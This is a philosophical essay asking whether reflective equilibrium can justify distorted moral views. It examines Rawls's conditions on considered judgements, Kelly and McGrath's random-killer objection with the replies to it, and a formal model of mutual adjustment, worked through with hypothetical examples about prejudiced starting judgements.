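# Can reflective equilibrium validate the moral views of people with distorted values?

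## What reflective equilibrium is and what it claims to show

Reflective equilibrium is a method for deciding what to believe, most often about right and wrong, by adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they agree. A person starts from moral views she already holds and looks for principles that account for them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she changes one or the other. The term also refers to the state she reaches when she finds nothing left to change. The American political philosopher John Rawls coined it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method as the dominant one in moral and political philosophy. Many philosophers use it without mentioning it, whenever they test a principle against an example and give up whichever they trust less.

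### From logic to ethics

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the idea in 1955, before it was called reflective equilibrium. He asked what could justify the rules of logic, including the inductive rules people use to reason from observed cases to unobserved ones. According to *Reflective Equilibrium* (Kauppinen and Hirvelä 2022), his answer was that rules and particular inferences justify each other. People amend a rule when it leads to an inference they will not accept, and they give up an inference when it breaks a rule they will not amend.

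A gambler watches a fair roulette wheel land on red eight times and infers that black is due. The inference feels natural, but it conflicts with a rule she relies on everywhere else, that one spin of a fair wheel has no influence on the next, so she drops the inference. Sometimes we reject the rule instead. "Whatever has always happened will go on happening" sounds sensible, but a forty-year-old man could use it to conclude that he will never die.

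Goodman admitted that this is circular, since the rules and the inferences support each other. But he thought the circle was virtuous, and that agreement between the two is all the justification either needs. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* reports that Harvey Siegel objected, asking why fit with people's practice of inference should justify anything if that practice needs correcting. The same objection applies to moral judgements, where people disagree far more about what needs correcting.

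Rawls, who credited Goodman in a footnote, replaced inferences with moral judgements and rules with moral principles. His subject was social justice, and he added an imagined choice called the original position. In it, people choose principles for their society without knowing their own wealth, talents or idea of a good life, so that nobody can tailor them to suit himself. Rawls then compared the principles they would choose with convictions he thought secure, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. If the two disagreed, he was prepared to revise either his description of the choice or the conviction. He called such convictions "provisional fixed points".

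Rawls calls the outcome an equilibrium because the person's principles and judgements coincide. He calls it reflective because she knows which principles her judgements conform to and what those principles rest on. He does not expect it to be permanent, since a new case or argument can always upset it.

### A worked example

Rawls began from considered judgements, which are moral judgements that a person makes confidently, calmly, with adequate information and without a personal stake. He excluded judgements that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer, because people often go wrong in these circumstances. (Rawls wrote that the person must have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge correctly; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads "ability" as including reasonable knowledge of the facts.) These conditions restrict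 how a person reaches a judgement but not its content, so even the conviction that random killing is a duty could in principle meet them.

A principle, by contrast, is a general moral rule that someone proposes to account for a person's judgements and extend them to new cases. Knight (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, gives a minimal example of a conflict between the two. The principle that lying is always wrong conflicts with the judgement that it would not be wrong to lie to save a life. With a few more judgements, the example shows the whole procedure. Suppose that Anna, on calm reflection, believes the following.

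- A seller should not lie to a buyer about the brakes of a car.
- Nobody should lie to a friend to get a loan.
- It is not wrong to lie to a would-be killer about where his victim is hiding.
- It is not wrong for a doctor to tell a dying patient that she will recover, if the truth would distress her.

Anna first tries the principle that lying is always wrong. It explains her views about the seller and the loan, but it also implies that lying to the killer is wrong. She is much surer of her view about the killer than of the principle, so she revises the principle to say that lying is wrong unless it is needed to stop someone from seriously harming another person.

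The doctor's lie still does not fit Anna's principle, because it does not stop anyone from doing harm. She could add an exception for lies that spare people distress, but she notices that it would also excuse a surgeon who hides a botched operation from his patient, and she is certain that the surgeon acts wrongly. Then she meets an argument she had not considered, that a dying woman has decisions to make about her last weeks and the lie takes them away from her. On reflection, Anna gives up her judgement that the doctor does right. She has now revised her principle once and her judgements once. Her principle agrees with her remaining judgements, and she can explain why.

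Anna may also have relied on a background theory, a view about something other than the judgements at issue that bears on which principles to accept. Perhaps she assumed that patients who learn they are dying cannot think clearly afterwards. Evidence that most of them can would weaken the case for the doctor's lie, even though it is not a moral judgement about lying.

Revisions in real debates can go further. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes people who think that rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race. Some of them change their minds when they consider that everyone ages but nobody changes race. If a health service applies the same rule to everyone over their whole lives, the rule can treat the old differently from the young and need not leave one person worse off than another.

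### Narrow and wide equilibrium

How far the method can change a person's views depends on what she considers. Rawls described two versions of it in *A Theory of Justice*, though he named them only later. In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person considers only principles that already match her initial judgements apart from minor discrepancies, and she ends with a tidier statement of what she thought before. In wide reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival principles and the arguments for them, and she makes her judgements and principles fit her background theories. Her sense of justice may then undergo what Rawls called "a radical shift". Rawls thought moral philosophy was concerned with the wide version.

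The background theories can be remote from the moral question. Kauppinen and Hirvelä give the example of personal identity. Rawls assumed that persons are separate in a way that prevents a benefit to one from making up for a harm to another. Derek Parfit thought the boundaries between persons were less deep. His view makes such trade-offs easier to accept and so favours utilitarianism, which holds that the right arrangement is the one that produces the most total well-being. A reader who agrees with Parfit about persons therefore has a reason to reconsider Rawls's principles of justice. Norman Daniels, who developed this part of the method, required background theories to have some support of their own and not merely repeat the judgements they help to assess.

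No one could reach wide equilibrium in the literal sense, because she would have to examine every principle she might plausibly bring her judgements into line with, and all the relevant arguments. Knight points out that this includes every combination of principles. Rawls settled for comparing his own principles with a few well-known rivals. He also left open whether a final equilibrium exists, whether there is only one, and whether a person's initial judgements affect where she ends up, and he thought it useless to speculate about these questions. The last question matters a good deal if her initial judgements are bad.

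Narrow equilibrium does little to correct distorted values. Someone who starts with contempt for a class of people and makes only minor adjustments will end with the same contempt, held more consistently. It settles little even among decent people, since one may reach a utilitarian narrow equilibrium and another a libertarian one, and the procedure gives no way to decide between them. If reflective equilibrium can do anything about distorted values, only its wide form can.

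### What the fit is meant to establish

Philosophers disagree about why agreement among a person's beliefs should count in favour of those beliefs. On the coherentist reading, a moral belief is justified by its coherence with the person's other beliefs, which means that the beliefs are consistent and that they support and explain one another. No belief needs any credibility of its own before the person begins adjusting them.

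On the modest foundationalist reading, considered judgements have some initial credibility, meaning there is some reason to trust them before considering how well they fit with other beliefs. Coherence can add to that credibility or lead a person to override it, but cannot create it from nothing.

Knight finds that the method relies on both coherence and the judgements a person actually holds. A person treats coherence as a reason to accept a belief, but if two systems are equally coherent, she prefers the one that contains her own judgements. Coherence alone cannot explain that preference.

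In *Rawls on Justification* (2006), T. M. Scanlon, a moral philosopher and one of the main defenders of reflective equilibrium, distinguished two purposes for the method. An inquirer may want to describe the moral outlook of a person or group, or to decide what to believe herself. Rawls somewhat encourages the descriptive purpose by comparing the theorist of justice to a linguist who states the rules behind a native speaker's sense of which sentences are well formed. But the linguist can stop at description because nobody asks whether the speaker *ought* to have that grammar, while people do ask whether someone ought to have the morality she has.

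In practice Rawls went well beyond description. Scanlon observes that when Rawls discusses what his principles imply, he mostly takes up cases where they conflict with common attitudes, and argues that the attitudes should give way. For instance, Rawls tells readers to stop thinking that justice requires pay in proportion to moral desert, which he would have had no reason to do if he only wanted to describe their views. Most later philosophers have followed the deliberative purpose. Distorted values cause trouble only for that purpose, because a description of a bigot's outlook can be accurate however bigoted the outlook is.

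Scanlon also distinguished between a person's being justified in accepting a principle and the principle's being justified. A juror who carefully weighs forged evidence may be justified in believing the defendant guilty, even though the case against the defendant is worthless. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon wrote that we may grant that someone is well informed and has searched conscientiously for equilibrium without drawing even the conclusion that she is justified in accepting the principles she reaches, "let alone the conclusion that those principles are justified".

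Saying that equilibrium "validates" a view can therefore mean several things. One is that equilibrium shows the view to be true. How likely this is depends on what moral truth is. Moral realists hold that moral truths do not depend on what anyone accepts, even after ideal reflection, so for them an equilibrium can at most be evidence. Constructivists hold that moral truths follow from a suitable standpoint or procedure of practical reasoning, and some would let a person's coherent set of beliefs determine what is morally true. A drawback, as Kauppinen and Hirvelä note, is that torture might then be wrong for one person and not for another. Scanlon is hard to place. A review of his *Being Realistic About Reasons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds that he sometimes treats the standards of a subject as determining what is true in it and sometimes as determining what it is reasonable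 to believe.

A weaker claim is that equilibrium makes a view reasonable to hold, whether or not it is true. But a person can be blameless for holding a belief and still fall short of the standards a believer ought to meet. Kauppinen and Hirvelä mention someone who thinks one job candidate is better than another because of a prejudice he does not know he has. His belief may cohere perfectly with everything else he thinks, but it is still open to criticism, since a more open-minded person in his position might have noticed the mistake.

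The third possibility is that equilibrium gives *other people* reason to act on the view. This does not follow from either of the others. Someone may justify a view to herself but have no reasons to offer people who start from different judgements, and Rawls's later work on politics was largely an attempt to find principles that citizens with different outlooks could each accept for their own reasons. Only one of the three senses applies to the juror's belief. It was reasonable but false, and once the forgery is known, it gives nobody a reason to keep the defendant in prison.

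### Where distorted values come from

Distorted values are moral judgements or basic concerns that lead a person to endorse a clearly wrong practice. They can arise in at least four ways, and reflective equilibrium has different resources for addressing each.

Factual error is the easiest distortion to correct. A father who keeps his daughters out of school because he believes that study damages their health has a false belief about medicine, and wide equilibrium takes medical knowledge into account. Correcting for self-interest depends largely on whether the person notices it. Rawls remarked that a man who knew he was wealthy might find it rational to propose that taxes for welfare are unjust, and the rule against judgements in which one has a stake is meant to catch such cases. Kauppinen and Hirvelä describe an imagined inquirer, Oona, who sets aside her belief that the American economy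 is unjust because she suspects that she may only envy the very rich, or may not understand how the economy works. But a man who sincerely believes he deserves his advantages will have no such suspicion, and so will see no reason to set his judgements aside.

Distortions from upbringing are even harder to filter out. Peter Singer suggested in 1974 that people's particular moral judgements may well derive from discarded religions, "warped views of sex and bodily functions", or customs that once helped a group to survive. A person can hold such judgements calmly and confidently, with no money at stake, and she may have learned her background theories from the same people who taught her the judgements.

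The last source is a basic concern that is mistaken in itself and involves no other error. Someone might give no weight to the suffering of strangers even though he knows that they suffer, gains nothing by ignoring it, and was not brought up to ignore it. Correcting his beliefs about the world would not change his values. Real people's distorted values usually have several sources. A landlord, for example, may have learned as a child that tenants are idle and may profit from still believing it. But the pure case matters because only the values themselves are left to correct.

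Suppose a person whose values are distorted in one of these ways starts from judgements that meet Rawls's conditions, considers the rival principles and the arguments for them, and reaches a wide equilibrium in which she still endorses the wrong practice. Does her equilibrium show that the practice is right? Does it make it reasonable for her to think so? Does it give anyone else a reason to go along with it? The answers may differ, and they may also depend on whether her values came from a mistake about the facts, her interests, her upbringing, or what she most basically cares about.

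## Which judgements may enter, and the person who thinks random killing is a duty

In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), the Princeton philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath asked what would happen if someone began reflective equilibrium with a judgement as bad as "One is morally required to occasionally kill randomly". They concluded that nothing in Rawls's account would exclude it.

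Imagine a man, Martin, who believes that every so often one ought to pick a stranger at random and kill him. He knows that his victims will suffer and that their families will grieve, and he takes no pleasure in it. No factual mistake, private interest or peculiar upbringing explains his belief, so it is a pure case of a basic concern that is mistaken in itself.

### Martin and Rawls's conditions

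The first of Rawls's conditions listed in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough* (Rechnitzer and Schmidt, 2022) is that the person must want to judge correctly. Martin, who thinks random killing is a duty, meets this condition. He finds the duty a burden and would be relieved to learn that he did not have it. Rawls later required only that the person have no apparent interest in judging wrongly (*Justice as Fairness: A Restatement*).

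Martin is also calm when he judges that random killing is a duty. Knight adds tiredness and intoxication to Rawls's list of conditions that make judgements unreliable, but Martin still holds this belief when he is sober and well rested.

It is less clear whether he has a stake in the matter. Rechnitzer and Schmidt wonder in a footnote whether he would accept that other people may kill *him* at random, though for the sake of argument they don't press the point. I see no reason why he could not accept it.

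He also meets the condition that judgements be held with confidence, since he has believed for years that random killing is a duty. If anything, he meets it more easily than most people, because fanatics tend to be surer of themselves.

Rawls's requirement of ability seems more likely to exclude Martin, but our only evidence that he lacks the ability to judge moral questions is the judgement itself. If having the ability means getting the right answers, we have to know those answers before we can apply the requirement, and then we hardly need the method. Rawls's own requirement was weaker. In his 1950 dissertation and a 1951 paper he required a "competent moral judge", but according to Rechnitzer and Schmidt any adult with intellectual integrity and some basic education would have qualified. Knight asks for minimal competence, such as having read something about the topic, and Martin may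 have read a good deal of moral philosophy.

Rawls's conditions remove judgements that have a familiar cause of error, such as fear or money, and Martin's error has no such cause.

### Unreasonable conclusions

Kelly and McGrath think it would be a good objection to a method if someone could follow it impeccably and end up with *unreasonable* views. They do not object that the method could lead to false beliefs, which any method for settling uncertain questions can do. The juror who carefully weighed forged evidence reached a false conclusion, but that is no reason for juries to stop weighing evidence.

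They argue that a person can follow reflective equilibrium impeccably and still hold an unreasonable view. Suppose that a person follows the method impeccably if she starts from all and only her considered judgements and reaches wide equilibrium without making a mistake. A considered judgement such as Martin's can be "utterly lacking in rational credibility" and may still remain once he has done all this. The argument does not depend on what moral truth is, because it concerns only whether equilibrium makes a view reasonable to hold.

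A defender might reply that no way of reasoning can turn bad premises into good conclusions. *Modus ponens* is the rule that takes us from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". If Martin believes that he must kill someone when the month has five Sundays, and this month has five, the rule takes him to the conclusion that he must kill someone this month, and nobody blames the rule for that. But *modus ponens* concerns only what follows from what. It doesn't require Martin to believe his premises, and he could respond to the conclusion by giving one of them up. Defenders of reflective equilibrium, which Scanlon has called "the only defensible method", offer it as a way of deciding what to believe about morality, so it has to do something about bad premises.

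Kelly and McGrath contrast the search for equilibrium with the methods of science. They imagine someone who holds baseless opinions about fruit flies and then studies them by the best scientific procedures. We would expect the research to correct those opinions eventually. An opinion that survived would no longer be unreasonable to hold, because it would have withstood a serious test. But they think Martin's belief could survive the search for equilibrium and be no more reasonable than before.

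According to Rechnitzer and Schmidt's account of the argument, people often miss the problem because of the examples they use. Rawls used the judgements that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. We already have good reason to believe both, and it is easy to suppose that this reason comes from their meeting his conditions.

### A judgement the conditions exclude

Kelly and McGrath also think that the conditions exclude judgements that ought to count. Their example is the proposition that a person of colour should not receive lesser consideration for being a person of colour. A person of colour stands to gain a great deal if others accept it, so it seems that Rawls would have her set it aside when working out her principles of justice. Kelly and McGrath find this plainly wrong. She has a strong interest in the proposition, but she typically also has a very good justification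 for believing it, and she would make a mistake if she ignored it.

A strict reading of the condition would disqualify almost everyone, since people who benefit from discrimination have a stake in the question too. Knight points out that practically any principle of social justice would affect the incomes of the people who write about it. He can only advise them to watch for bias and to be especially careful before rejecting a principle that would leave them worse off.

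Rechnitzer and Schmidt suggest a more charitable reading of Rawls. The woman asks herself whether she would still agree with her judgement if the matter did not affect her, and she drops it only if she holds it purely out of self-interest. On that reading she can keep her judgement. But they doubt that she should have to pass such a test before she starts. Even the immediate thought "I am being treated unfairly here" may be informative, and she cannot tell whether it is only self-interest until she examines it alongside her other beliefs.

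Edward (2022), in *Reflective equilibrium, considered moral judgments, and interests*, tries to save the condition by arguing that she can leave the proposition out and lose nothing. She can start instead from judgements in which she has less of a stake, such as that it was wrong for a university to fire Sally for her height, David for his weight and John-Peter for his tattoo, since their jobs did not depend on these things. Edward thinks principles that account for these judgements will also protect people against discrimination by skin colour.

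They will if they treat skin colour as one more irrelevant characteristic, but a racist denies that it is one. He can agree about Sally, David and John-Peter and adopt the principle that employers must ignore whatever affects neither a person's work nor her moral standing. He can still insist that colour affects moral standing, and his principle fits all three cases. The woman cannot reject it without the judgement she has just set aside. Edward himself worries in a note that some groups have suffered so much prejudice that they need explicit rules to protect them.

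### Starting from justified judgements

Rawls's conditions admit Martin's judgement and seem to exclude the woman's because they concern the state a person is in when she judges, and someone can be in an excellent state without having a good reason for what she thinks. Kelly and McGrath therefore propose to start only from judgements the person is already justified in holding. The woman may then use her judgement about discrimination, however much it matters to her, but Martin may not use his, however calm he is. Rechnitzer and Schmidt call this a strong filter because it requires a positive reason to believe a judgement. They call Rawls's conditions a weak filter because those conditions only remove obvious sources of error.

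Kelly and McGrath recognise a drawback to this remedy. If the starting judgements must be justified before the adjusting begins, something other than reflective equilibrium has to justify them. Adjustment may still help a person to extend her justified beliefs to new cases and to settle conflicts between them, but it no longer explains where the justification comes from. Richard Brandt had already argued in 1979 that coherence does little to justify beliefs unless some of them are credible to begin with. For Kelly and McGrath, the interesting question is therefore which features make some starting judgements more reasonable than others, and how we can recognise those features, rather than how to reach equilibrium.

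Many defenders of reflective equilibrium would rather not decide in advance which judgements may enter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their objection that an initial filter settles what counts as justification before anyone has considered the subject, when reflection should settle it. A filter chosen first might also conflict with theories people later accept.

Knight also worries that a strong filter would exclude some of our best judgements. For example, he firmly believes that no fellow citizen should starve if it is avoidable. If someone asked him for evidence, he could say that the starving person will be in pain, lose her capacities and eventually die, but those facts alone do not show that anyone ought to prevent it. The judgement seems plausible to him before any theorising, and he thinks this is enough to admit it, though not enough to guarantee that it survives.

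Kelly and McGrath could answer that a person may be justified in believing something without having evidence to cite. They would then have to explain what justifies the judgement about starvation but not the one about killing. Knight's test, however, does not exclude Martin, because a duty to kill at random seems plausible to *him* before any theorising.

A milder filter would exclude only judgements that involve bad logic or mistakes of fact. Knight accepted such a filter in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* (2006) but had dropped it by 2017, arguing that people often disagree about what counts as an error and should settle this along with everything else. The filter would not exclude Martin's belief, which contains neither a contradiction nor a claim about the facts.

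### Whether the method protects itself

Edward thinks that Rawls's conditions do restrict the content of judgements, though indirectly. In *Against evil reflective equilibrium* (2022), Edward describes a person in a crowd who judges that he is morally required to kill a few random people there. After judging the same in a second crowd and a third, he adopts a principle that agrees with these judgements, namely that one must kill a few people at random in any crowded situation.

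Someone who thinks random killing is a duty, and who uses reflective equilibrium, presumably thinks that one ought to use it. The method tells him to set aside judgements he makes when he is upset or frightened. If people acted on his principle, they would be upset or frightened much of the time and could rarely or never use the method. The method itself therefore gives him a reason to reject the principle. Even Edward says only that this will "hopefully" prevent evil equilibria.

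The argument has some force against massacres in every crowd. In a footnote, Edward asks whether evil principles that apply only in very peculiar contexts might still enter. I think they can, and the contexts need not even be very peculiar. Martin believes in killing *occasionally*. If the killings are rare enough, or look like accidents, most people will be calm most of the time and can reflect as much as they like. A principle that allowed killings only in some distant region would disturb the reflection of people elsewhere even less. A person can also think they ought to use the method without thinking that others must be able to.

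The reason Edward gives the killer for stopping, that frightened people make poor moral philosophers, is also odd. It is true, but it is not the main reason killing them is wrong.

### Admitting more

Other defenders want to relax the conditions instead. In his 2006 paper, Knight objects to the requirement of confidence. He imagines two principles, P and Q, that each give a verdict on the same ten cases. A woman leans slightly towards P's verdict in all ten. She is completely certain of one of Q's verdicts and has no confidence in the other nine. If only confident judgements count, she has to prefer Q, because her one confident judgement supports it. Knight accepts that this one certainty may outweigh everything else, but he finds it bizarre to give her ten weak judgements no weight at all.

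In his later example, someone is certain that the state should protect its citizens from terrorism, and less certain that citizens have rights to privacy, to a public trial and to protection from long detention before trial. If that person sets aside the less certain judgements, they may end up with a principle that allows almost any breach of civil rights in the name of security, even though most of their own judgements conflict with it.

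This matters for people with distorted values. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also by Knight, describes a person with far-right commitments who still feels some attraction to equality and liberty, though he has little confidence in these values and only a vague idea of what they involve. The confidence requirement would exclude these hesitant judgements at the start and leave his firmer commitments in place, even though the hesitant ones are the best material he has for correcting the others. If he is allowed to keep them, he may discover a principle that supports them and explains why they appealed to him.

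Rechnitzer and Schmidt would drop all the entry conditions. They borrow an example from de Maagt, who points out that when most people regarded homosexuality as a sin, someone who thought otherwise may well have been hesitant about it. They also argue against requiring calm, since anger can alert a person to an injustice she cannot yet put into words. And they suspect that people who have admitted only their most confident judgements will be more reluctant to revise them.

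They think a person should treat self-interest and strong emotion as reasons to trust a judgement less while she is adjusting her beliefs, not as grounds for excluding it beforehand. They grant that sorting judgements in advance saves time, but think moral philosophers are seldom short of it. The only entry requirement they keep is that she be at least slightly committed to the judgement, even if only as a working hypothesis.

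Knight disagrees with Rechnitzer and Schmidt about the other conditions. He thinks that reflection cannot make up for being drunk or knowing nothing about the subject, because these things spoil the reflection as well. He is right that they spoil it, but it doesn't follow that a person must discard every judgement she first made in a bad state. A woman who decides at midnight, furious, that her employer has cheated her can reconsider that judgement in the morning, as long as she is calm when she decides whether to keep it. So Knight is right to demand good conditions throughout the process, and Rechnitzer and Schmidt are right that an angry or hesitant judgement may enter it.

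Relaxing the conditions also lets in any hesitant prejudices a decent person has, though she will have plenty of other judgements to set against them. It does not help with Martin, who met the old conditions and has no doubts about killing for the new ones to let in.

### Relying on the process

If the entry conditions do not exclude Martin's belief, only the reflection that follows can remove it. Knight accepts this, as do Rechnitzer and Schmidt. They object that Kelly and McGrath concentrate on the starting judgements as if the final principles simply repeated them. That may be roughly true of narrow equilibrium, but Knight thinks it "extremely likely" that a belief like Martin's will not survive the search for a wide equilibrium.

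Rechnitzer and Schmidt explain why. Martin cannot stick to his belief simply because he wants to. He has to answer strong arguments against it, such as those from human rights or some version of the Golden Rule. He also needs a system in which his beliefs support one another, and a duty of random killing is hard to connect to anything else. Rechnitzer and Schmidt find it very hard to imagine even one argument for it whose premises are all credible in themselves.

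This is a good reply if Martin is otherwise much like us. A man who believes in both human rights and random killing will probably have to give up the belief in killing. But an argument from human rights persuades only someone who accepts its premises, and Rechnitzer and Schmidt acknowledge that they are assuming something about what people believe. They also admit that they cannot prove that the judgement won't survive.

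Knight has two further replies for the case where it does. One is that the method has not led Martin to an unreasonable view, because he held it from the start. Any complaint, Knight says, should be about the life that gave him such a belief. I do not find this convincing. We can doubt a method that leaves an unreasonable belief in place even if it did not cause the belief, just as a patient can doubt a treatment that does not cure his pneumonia. The method can also lead to new unreasonable beliefs. Edward's killer began with judgements about three crowds and ended with a principle about all crowds.

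Knight also replies that the fruit fly comparison makes science look better than it is, because Kelly and McGrath do not say what the scientist's baseless opinions are. In the example he supplies, she believes that God created fruit flies in specific acts within the last 10,000 years, as scripture describes, and that she has a religious duty to disregard all evidence to the contrary. Knight thinks she could follow the best scientific procedures impeccably and her opinions would still be unreasonable. He concludes that neither science nor reflective equilibrium is guaranteed to rid people of unreasonable beliefs, but that both are more likely than the alternatives to give them reasonable ones.

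The comparison with Martin fails because the scientist's position depends mainly on the third of these beliefs. A scientist who disregards all the evidence against her views on the origin of flies is not following the best scientific procedures on that question. Without the third belief, she would have to face the evidence about the age of the species, and we would expect her to give up the other two. Martin does not need to disregard anything, since he can listen to every argument and find that none starts from premises he accepts.

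Knight describes a difference between moral theory and science that further weakens his comparison of them. A moral theorist may drop a confident judgement because it conflicts with a principle she finds compelling, but Knight says it would be quite improper for a scientist to drop a confident empirical judgement because it did not fit her favourite hypothesis. Scientists are therefore limited in what they may adjust to make their beliefs fit, and Martin works without those limits. The weaker conclusion may still be true, since reflective equilibrium can be better than the alternatives even if it fails with Martin.

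Rechnitzer and Schmidt are more willing to accept the result. They observe that a claim can look absurd and turn out to be justified, as Heisenberg's uncertainty principle did in physics. If the duty of random killing belonged to a wide equilibrium, they say, we could explain why we had been wrong to think it absurd. But we could do so only if the duty belonged to our own equilibrium. Physicists accepted the uncertainty principle because of evidence that people could check regardless of what they first thought of the principle. If the killing judgement survives only in Martin's equilibrium, he may have an explanation that satisfies only him.

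In a footnote, they concede that it would then be reasonable for Martin to accept the judgement that random killing is a duty, but they do not claim that this would make the judgement true. They add that other people could reach a different equilibrium and act on that, so his neighbours would have no reason to let him kill.

Kelly and McGrath could reply that a method which makes Martin's belief reasonable, even if only for him, has the fault they described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that a defender of the method could instead say that such a person's views may be unjustified even though they are in equilibrium. She would not have to call Martin reasonable, but she would be agreeing with Kelly and McGrath that equilibrium is not enough for justification.

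## How mutual adjustment treats a bad starting point

Rechnitzer and Schmidt would let distorted judgements into reflective equilibrium and rely on mutual adjustment to expose them. The usual descriptions of the method make it hard to tell whether adjustment would do this, because they don't specify which judgements or principles a person should give up, or how many judgements to give up for a simpler principle. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun 2021) supplies such rules in a formal model that a computer can run, so we can start the model from a bad starting point and see where it ends up.

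### How the model works

The model begins with a list of sentences on some topic, their negations, and a fixed set of valid arguments that connect them. A person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts. They may contain a hidden contradiction, but she never accepts both a sentence and its negation. Her *theory* consists of sentences from the same list, which she uses as principles, and it must be fully consistent.

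Every combination of commitments and theory gets a score, which depends on three measures.

- *Account* is how well the theory agrees with her commitments. It falls when the theory contradicts a commitment, fails to imply one, or implies something she does not accept.
- *Systematicity* is high when a few principles imply a lot.
- *Faithfulness* is how well her current commitments preserve the ones she started with. She loses nothing by adding new ones.

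Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and the total score is

Z(C, T | C₀) = a · A(C, T) + s · S(T) + f · F(C | C₀)

Here C stands for her current commitments, T for her theory and C₀ for the commitments she started with. A, S and F stand for account, systematicity and faithfulness, and their weights a, s and f add up to one. Beisbart and colleagues set a to 0.35, s to 0.55 and f to 0.10 in their main examples.

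*Virtuously Circular* (Freivogel 2023), a dissertation about the model, explains how to calculate the measures. For account, we count each sentence on the list and its negation as one. We add 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each sentence it implies that the person does not accept. We then divide the total by the number of sentences, square the result and subtract it from 1. Faithfulness works the same way, with a penalty of 1 for each starting commitment the person has dropped or denied. For systematicity, we subtract one from the number of principles, divide by the number of sentences the theory implies, square the result and subtract it from 1.

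The person then revises in alternating steps. She holds her commitments fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest score, then holds that theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest score. If several options tie for best, she keeps her current one if it is among them, and otherwise chooses at random. She stops when neither step changes anything. No step can lower her score and there are only finitely many combinations, so she always stops.

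She may not stop at the best combination, because she changes either her theory or her commitments at each step, never both. Beisbart and colleagues ran the process from 500 random starting points and found that it reached a best-scoring combination in 95% of cases. In three quarters of those, the theory implied all of the person's commitments and nothing else, which they require for a "full" reflective equilibrium.

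One of their examples shows how the process treats a judgement that does not fit. The example has seven sentences, two of which, P and Q, can serve as broad principles. P implies judgements 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6, while Q implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. Someone starts by accepting Q, 3, 4 and 5, which is inconsistent because Q rules out 4. If she takes P as her theory and keeps all her commitments, she scores 0.982. She ends up giving up Q and accepting everything P implies, which scores 0.998.

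Removing Q is an improvement if Q is a prejudice and the other judgements are decent. But if Q is the one decent conviction in a prejudiced outlook, the process would remove it for the same reason.

The formula also gives any theory with a single principle the highest score for systematicity, even if the principle implies nothing but itself. Someone whose only commitment was to random killing could adopt it as her theory and score a perfect 1. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean 2024) examines such "trivial" results, where a theory of one principle accompanies a single commitment, and considers other ways to measure systematicity. Real people have more than one commitment, so we need an example with several.

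### Ten judgements about one group

The following example is a simplified illustration, not a run of the model. Its faithfulness measure is linear, so it equals the share of starting judgements that survive.

Oskar has ten judgements about a minority in his country. Seven exclude its members from moral protection. For example, he thinks settlers may take their land and employers need not pay them. The other three include them. He thinks it would be wrong to torture a member of the group for fun, break a promise to one, or let one of their children drown.

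He considers two theories. The exclusionary theory denies that members of the group have any moral claims. If he adopts it, he keeps seven of his judgements and reverses three. The egalitarian theory gives the same claims to everyone who can suffer. If he adopts it, he keeps three and reverses seven. After these changes, either theory accounts for everything he believes, so both score 1.0 on account.

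Suppose the exclusionary theory scores 0.6 on systematicity because it needs separate rules for converts, children of mixed marriages and group members who have moved abroad. The egalitarian theory needs no such rules and scores 0.9.

| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Total with weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exclusionary | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
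| Egalitarian | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

When systematicity has a weight of 0.5 and faithfulness 0.2, the egalitarian theory scores 0.81 and the other theory 0.74. Oskar gives up most of what he believed about the group, although more than twice as many of his initial judgements supported the other theory. So adjustment can overturn a majority of bad judgements if the good ones fit into a better system, as Knight hoped it would for the man with far-right commitments and a vague attraction to equality.

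When systematicity has a weight of 0.3 and faithfulness 0.4, the exclusionary theory wins by 0.76 to 0.69. Oskar's judgements and the two theories are the same as before, and he has made no mistake in either calculation. The egalitarian theory is 0.3 better on systematicity and 0.4 worse on faithfulness, so it wins only if the weight on systematicity is more than four thirds of the weight on faithfulness. (Squaring the losses, as the real model does, would not help him. If the ten judgements were the only sentences that counted, faithfulness would be 0.91 and 0.51, and the gap would still be 0.4.)

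Telling people to care more about systematicity may not help, because it can favour the worse theory. Suppose that Greta has ten judgements about people with severe intellectual disabilities. Seven protect these people and three do not. One of the three is her suspicion that it is permissible for hospitals to put them last in the queue for transplants. Her egalitarian theory scores 0.6 on systematicity. It is complicated because it has to explain what we owe to people with very different needs and who may decide for those who cannot decide for themselves. The rival theory says that we owe things only to those who can keep agreements with us. It is much simpler and scores 0.9.

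With the weights that improved Oskar's views, Greta's egalitarian theory scores 0.74 and the exclusionary one scores 0.81, so she abandons seven decent judgements for a neater theory. The calculation is the same as Oskar's with the labels swapped, and nothing in it depends on which judgements are right.

Greta's case is plausible, since simple moral theories are often brutal. "Only my own interests matter" is about as simple as a theory can be, and most decent people's views about family, strangers, animals and promises are much messier.

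A defender could reply that Greta is surely more certain that disabled people matter than that hospitals may put them last. The model treats all commitments alike, but Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic version might give more weight to those a person holds more firmly. That change would probably protect Greta's belief that disabled people matter, but it would also protect Oskar's prejudices if he is surer of them than of his three kinder judgements.

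### Who sets the weights

Critics since Brandt have complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, leaving people too close to where they began. Beisbart and colleagues answer that this depends on the weights, and that much of the debate has therefore been premature. They do not settle whether the method requires particular weights, whether the weights vary with the topic, or whether each person may choose her own.

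If each person chooses their own weights, Oskar can give faithfulness a weight of 0.4 and keep his current views, and nobody can accuse him of misusing the method. Beisbart and colleagues admit that the method might then "seem quite arbitrary".

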